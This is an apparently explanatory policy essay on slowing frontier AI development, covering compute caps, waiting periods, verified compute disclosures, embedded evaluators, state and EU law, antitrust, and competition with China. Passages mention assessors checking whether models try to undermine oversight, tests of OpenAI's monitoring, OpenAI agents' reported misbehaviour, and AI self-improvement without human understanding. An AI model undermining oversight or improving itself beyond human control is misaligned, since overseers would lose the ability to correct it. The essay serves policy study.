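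Later versions gave the companies more flexibility. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions for doing so included announcing the change and judging that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's replacement framework of February 2026 separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and relies more on published risk reports.

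Both revisions make a company's restraint depend partly on its rivals, as the models of competition would predict. A developer that set a strict safety condition for development in 2023 was promising to accept a disadvantage later, without knowing how close its rivals would be.

Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that the company decided these models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security". The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision.

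This is better evidence of restraint than a written promise, because the company accepted a delay while its rivals kept going. Lifland estimates, however, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety work. That may matter more, because it reduces how much capability work the company can do during the six weeks.

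### Amodei's outline for a law

The purest speed limit would set a maximum capability for each date, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model. Amodei's outline for federal legislation, published on November 30, 2026, combines a narrower speed limit with gates. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

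Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, but it would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

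Under the speed limit, the waiting period described earlier, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help improve the next. An agency could lengthen this period substantially. In Leicht's terms, this restricts an input, the AI labour available for research, much as the nine-month rule does. Amodei wants to separate ordinary uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, from what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. He believes AI cannot do that yet but may be able to soon.

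A wait would affect this process most if each generation were quick to build. In a hypothetical case where each model could build a better one in two weeks, a developer could go through 26 generations in a year. A 60-day wait after each generation would reduce that to about five, and a 90-day wait to three or four, provided that older models contributed nothing in the meantime. If each generation took a year to build, the same wait would matter much less.

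Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In the example, that wait would still allow 13 generations a year. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

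Lifland supports the assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators, and considers the waiting period promising but too short. Amodei would rather block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than cap research compute, but Lifland prefers the cap, for the reasons Westover gives. Given the state of risk assessment, Lifland also doubts that any procedure can prevent contested judgments about which models to block, though he would still rather have the government make those judgments than the companies.

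Lifland's two main disagreements with Amodei are broader. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, and he thinks gaining enough time would probably require an international agreement. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland reads him as implying that a domestic slowdown would be enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly objects that Amodei asserts this optimism about careful engineering without arguing for it. Mowshowitz does agree with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm.

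### Waiting for a danger threshold

A government could also write the rule now but leave it inactive. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) treat pacing as conditional in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Developers would move resources away from automated AI research only once that research crossed a danger threshold.

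Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* mostly proposes preparations that are expected to be useful even if nobody ever slows down AI development. For example, it recommends that companies disclose more about the automation of their research, so that outside experts could project where that automation is heading. AI companies used to be more open. As recently as 2020, according to the piece, OpenAI published detailed information on GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data.

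This plan causes no delay if the danger never arrives, but it works only if someone notices the danger in time. Suppose a government needs six months to confirm that developers have crossed the threshold and to make them respond. At 14 points a year on the Epoch index, the best model would be 7 points past the threshold by then, or 14 points past at twice that rate. The threshold would have to be set lower by at least that much. Six months may be optimistic, because METR's reviewers could not tell whether Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

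### How the rules compare

| Rule | When it slows development most | If safety research proves weak | Who bears the main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors or cap | At once | Dangerous models still arrive, only later | Developers that depend on having the best model |
| Limit on the age of models used in research | When AI does much of the research | The same | Developers with the strongest new models |
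| Safety gate | When a model fails its assessment | Development stops, or assessors give way | Developers with poor safeguards |
| Trigger at a danger threshold | After the threshold | Depends on the rule that takes effect | Nobody before the threshold |

The AI Futures Project most wants to slow the end of the takeoff period, when the danger is greatest and AI systems are most useful for safety research. A constant limit on compute instead gains most of its extra time at lower capability levels. A limit on the age of models comes closer to this goal. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) nevertheless judges that a cap alone is about as good as an age limit alone, or slightly better, and that the best policy would combine the immediate effect of a cap with the later effect of an age limit.

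Gan's results support early delay more strongly than the group does, unless both safety research becomes much more productive with stronger models and much of the early knowledge goes out of date. The group's members disagree about when to begin. All of them would slow development aggressively once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some think starting now would clearly be good, while others expect an aggressive slowdown today to make little difference or help only slightly.

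The rules differ most if researchers make almost no progress on alignment. A compute cap would then delay development by a year and do little else, and according to Gan, a slowdown without useful safety research slightly raises the risk. A strict gate would hold dangerous models back for as long as necessary, but companies would press hardest for a lower standard after waiting years without knowing when they could proceed.

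Customers could benefit from the floors. In Dean and Larsen's disclosure, they get about a fifth of the company's compute, and a 70 percent floor would more than triple that. They could use existing models more but would wait longer for better ones. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers, and Leicht notes the cynical view that this suits a company better at distributing products than at making breakthroughs. A rule that burdens some developers much less than others may be easier to pass, but the developers it burdens most will have good reason to fight it.

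### The case against restricting development

Some people would reject all these rules. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on better chips and growing investment, and in the short run only on investment. Investors follow momentum, so if a pause broke it, the money might not return for a long time, and humanity might never build superintelligence. In wolajacy's view, this would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will eventually die anyway.

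KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt to AI development is unlikely to be permanent, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. She also thinks regulating too much would do far less harm than regulating too little, because too much regulation usually only delays AI.

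wolajacy is probably right that a halt would frighten investors, many of whom are paying for models far better than today's. But it is a large step from a collapse in investment to a permanent end to progress. Chips would keep improving, as wolajacy accepts, so a later generation could build the same models for less money. For people who are old or ill now, a delay of decades would be almost as bad as a permanent one, and Grace's reply does little for them.

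The argument also applies much less to most of the rules above than to a pause. Under the compute floors, a developer could sell 70 percent of its compute to customers and would probably earn more in the short run than it does now. It could also keep its products on the market during a wait of 60 to 90 days.

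## Whether pacing rules can be verified and enforced

To check whether a developer is following any of these rules, a verifier would have to know how much compute the developer has, what it uses the compute for, whether the work it calls safety research really is that, and how capable its unreleased models are. Outsiders can roughly estimate total compute from chip sales and electricity use. For the rest, they depend mostly on what the developer tells them.

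Lifland argues that almost any rule milder than switching off the chips requires auditors to check both how much compute a developer has and what it is used for, even if the rule never mentions compute. An auditor enforcing a waiting period, for example, has to know that no research job in the company is running the restricted model, and one enforcing a safety gate has to know that no unapproved training run is under way. An auditor who can see only nine tenths of a developer's chips can't confirm either.

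### Compute disclosures

The verified disclosure that Dean and Larsen describe starts with the developer logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip type, the hours used and who started the job. Entries for research jobs also include the code and datasets, and entries for jobs that run a model include the model's name and the amount of text it processed. The entries link to one another, so an auditor who finds an AI agent doing research can trace what started it and what it started. The log includes transcripts, except where a customer's contract forbids the developer to keep them.

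The developer then converts the hours into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capability work and other work, partly with AI and partly by hand. It also estimates how much compute sat idle. This produces a breakdown like the invented one earlier, in which capability research took 66 percent of compute.

Next, the developer publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those it classed as non-capability work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that class were really used for capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 percent of the time. If the figure were 2 percent, one sample would do so only 45 percent of the time, but a year of samples almost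 certainly would. Readers would still have to recognise from the description that a project was mislabelled.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want developers to publish it where misreporting carries a penalty, first in the safety frameworks that California requires and later in financial statements. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures much more carefully if they could be liable for mistakes.

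Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could verify a real slowdown, because a binding limit would put developers under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that auditors using additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent despite that pressure. This figure is the designers' estimate, not a trial result.

Whether a 6 percent error is acceptable depends on the rule. If the error is 6 percent of the developer's total compute, a developer could appear to meet a 15 percent cap on capability research while using up to 21 percent, which is still far below the 66 percent in the invented disclosure. But the AI Futures Project's compute floors would leave only 5 percent for capability research, so the error could exceed the whole allowance. A looser cap may therefore be easier to enforce than a strict one.

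### Evaluators inside the companies

Compute records do not show how capable or how well aligned an unreleased model is. Until recently, outside testers often saw only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Some of the worst risks come from models a company uses internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

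There is a precedent for inspecting AI developers more closely. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a developer was about to release a model.

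In September 2026, Amodei proposed making such access permanent. Embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks.

Karpf objects that banks have supervisors because the government requires them and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. Without that legal backing, he expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that for similar work, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn as much, he expects the money to come from people invested in the company.

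Bank regulation partly protects examiners from the influence of the banks they supervise. Fees from banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, but its examiners work for the government and a bank can't dismiss them. Senior examiners must also wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. However, supervisors don't always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

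Anthropic has gone further than its rivals in giving independent evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. One of its conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the METR team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

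In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants to slow the race. But METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts, who can't check it, might have read it differently.

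METR did have the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Bank examiners' reports are also mostly secret, but examiners can report to an agency that can order the bank to change. Evaluators who can't report to such an agency depend much more on publicity, so redactions reduce their influence more.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" too. The company announced its first four assessors on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

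| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitoring planned | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
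| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the inside of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These assessors see less of the company than an employee does. Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

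The terms give the assessors some protection. According to an Apollo statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions its staff will work under.

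Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he thinks it clearly falls short of Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right. A six-week review can find real faults in alignment tests, but it can't show that a developer is keeping to a limit on capability research. METR's team at Anthropic is closer to being able to do that, though Anthropic has made no promise about its research compute that the team could check.

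### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies most strictly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computation. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so SB 53 is one of the few laws that cover unreleased models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

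New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

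None of the three sets a safety share or limits how fast a developer may advance. But SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. If a company wrote a 15 percent cap on capability research into its framework, California could fine it for breaking the cap. The company could still change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter rate, so the fine alone would not deter a developer of that size, though the bad publicity might.

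The EU's AI Act has larger penalties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Developers of the most capable of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. They must also document the compute used to train each model, but not how they divide compute among different kinds of research.

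The Commission can restrict a model, much as a safety gate would, but this power applies mainly to models on the European market. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far the exemption extends. Pacing mostly concerns this earlier work, so the act, though the strictest of the four laws, would do little to enforce pacing unless it were amended.

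### The White House Accord and earlier promises

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document describes four layers of safety checks, including outside assessments and independent board-level oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that the companies committed to internal controls.

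The Super Intelligence Accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Gan points out that it contains no penalties and does not address how fast companies develop AI. Its audits could still reduce risk by getting companies to put more effort into safety, but in Gan's model each developer has as much to gain from speeding up as it did before. The accord leaves room for future "laws or regulations". Amodei called it only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

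In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies agreed to eight voluntary White House commitments on matters such as security testing and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

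These scores probably understate compliance, since a company gets no credit for security measures it keeps secret, and it has good reasons to keep some secret. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping a promise in secret or breaking it. The low scores are a bad sign for pacing rules, because outsiders would need more information to verify a limit on research than to verify most of the 2023 commitments.

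The promise made at the Seoul summit in 2024 was easier to check, because each company had to publish a safety framework. Of the 20 companies that eventually signed, METR counted 12 with a published framework by the end of 2025. Companies seem to keep promises more often when they promise to publish a document, because publishing takes little effort and a missing document is obvious. Giving up research compute would be a much bigger sacrifice, and OpenAI's Superalignment pledge suggests that a company may not follow through when nobody specifies the amount for each year or audits it.

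### Antitrust law

Companies might solve part of the problem by agreeing to slow down, but American law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that break it can face criminal fines of up to $100 million, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. An agreement between competitors to limit what they produce is a standard example of a violation, and an agreement to limit capability research looks similar.

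Good intentions, such as a concern for safety, are a weak defence in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society and held that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress.

Antitrust officials also have reasons to be suspicious of agreements to slow down. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the major American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduced exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting it. If the accusation was right, an agreement not to outpace one another delayed a safeguard. And in Gan's model, the pace that maximises AI companies' joint payoff, which gives no weight to customers, is close to a complete stop. A regulator would have trouble telling a sincere agreement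 to slow down from a cartel using safety as a pretext.

Because the law concerns agreements, a company can still slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027. The legal risk also depends on what companies agree to do. Shared methods for testing models would probably raise few objections, but a shared limit on research compute would be much harder to defend.

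Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could pass a limit that binds every developer, which would make an agreement unnecessary. It could also exempt a specific kind of agreement from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act is a precedent for this, since it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. Either approach would also address the complaint that companies should not set the terms themselves.

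### Rivalry with China

Many opponents of pacing think any slowdown would give China the lead, because a US law would not bind Chinese developers. In a 2025 interview with The New York Times, Vice President JD Vance asked whether China would pause too if the US did, and worried that if it did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. If the American lead is only a few months, a year's delay could plausibly erase it.

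In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the US lead in compute matters more here than its lead in research. The US is only a few months ahead in research but has about nine times as much AI compute as China, a gap that would take years to close. A leading US company has roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research speed rises less than proportionally with compute, so Parrack estimates that the US company would progress about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could match its rival's speed with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for customers, safety and security.

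These figures can be used to estimate the effect of Dean and Larsen's 15 percent cap. If both companies now devote 66 percent of their compute to capability research and only the American one obeys the cap, it would have about 0.8 times as much research compute as its rival. By Parrack's conversion, its research would be roughly 11 percent slower. China would gain a little over a month for each year of the cap, which matters but is far too little to end the American lead immediately.

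Parrack also expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the work. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute, the US has 9, and each uses half a unit for research. The US then has 8.5 units left to run AI workers for its economy and armed forces, and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three US companies each used half a unit to do the same research, the ratio would be 15 to 1.

Pacing could delay companies less than it appears to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these problems. It would also give companies time to protect their models from spies. Without that protection, China could steal much of the American lead overnight. Lifland points out that if a rule delays only training runs, new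 methods will build up in the meantime, and spies could steal those too.

The argument depends on export controls continuing to restrict China's access to chips, and on American compute being usable. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while competing US companies could not. If four American companies split the US total equally (a hypothetical split), each would still have 2.25 times as much compute as all of China. A company with a smaller share could fall behind China's pooled compute.

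The more serious limit is that the advantage allows only so much slowing. If a US company is 1.9 times as fast as its rival, it can slow to about half speed without losing ground. That would stretch the 18-month takeoff period in Gan's models to about 34 months. Any further slowing would use up the lead, so the total gain is perhaps a year and a half or two years, which is about what Amodei hopes for.

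The AI Futures Project wants far more time than that. Lifland expects a sufficient slowdown to take many years, so he thinks the US probably needs an agreement with China. He proposes an early pause partly to show China that the US is serious about negotiating. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the US could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

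Parrack and Lifland therefore disagree more about alignment than about China. If two extra years would be enough to make AI safe, the US can probably delay that long on its own. But if it would take ten, no advantage in compute is large enough, because China would eventually build the dangerous systems itself.

An agreement between the US and China would also need verification, and the two governments trust each other much less than Anthropic trusts METR. Inspectors would have to account for both countries' chips and training runs, possibly including military ones. The governments have begun with something smaller, and Amodei applauds the White House's steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He would also keep restricting China's supply of chips, and backs three bills for that purpose, according to Mowshowitz. Lifland would accept some of the same pressure only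 if negotiations failed. Cutting off a rival's chips is in obvious tension with asking it to slow down voluntarily, though the US could also offer to ease the restrictions in return.

### Who should set the pace?

Karpf accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but thinks AI companies should not be left to pace themselves. He complains that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. He expects the company to revise the proposals if they hinder it. Sacks went further after Amodei outlined his legislation in November, calling it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry or company bends regulation to serve its own interests, usually against smaller rivals or the public.

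The charge has some merit. A company in the lead benefits if nobody can overtake it, and Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to make AI safer "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Large companies can also afford audits more easily than small ones. Anthropic could be right about the danger and still propose the version of each rule that suits it best.

But several of the proposals would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. A waiting period before developers can use a much stronger model for research would slow the developer with the strongest model the most, and in late 2026 that is Anthropic or OpenAI. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm and let states pass stricter laws, whereas companies that capture regulators usually want one lenient federal law and protection from lawsuits. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, as California and New York largely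 do with their revenue thresholds.

Karpf's objection applies at least as much to the accord that Sacks praised as to Amodei's plan. Under the accord, the largest companies police themselves, choose their evaluators and face no penalties, so they have more control over their own oversight than they would under Amodei's law. Karpf would prefer stronger government enforcement, and cites the former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, who has pointed out that the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

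Amodei partly agrees. He made his first commitment voluntarily but asked governments to require the same of every frontier developer. The remaining disagreement is over who designs the rules and appoints the evaluators. Lawmakers who distrust Anthropic could adopt embedded evaluators and have a public agency choose and pay them, using fees from the companies. They could also choose the compute cap that the AI Futures Project, which sells no AI models, favours over the waiting period that Amodei favours.
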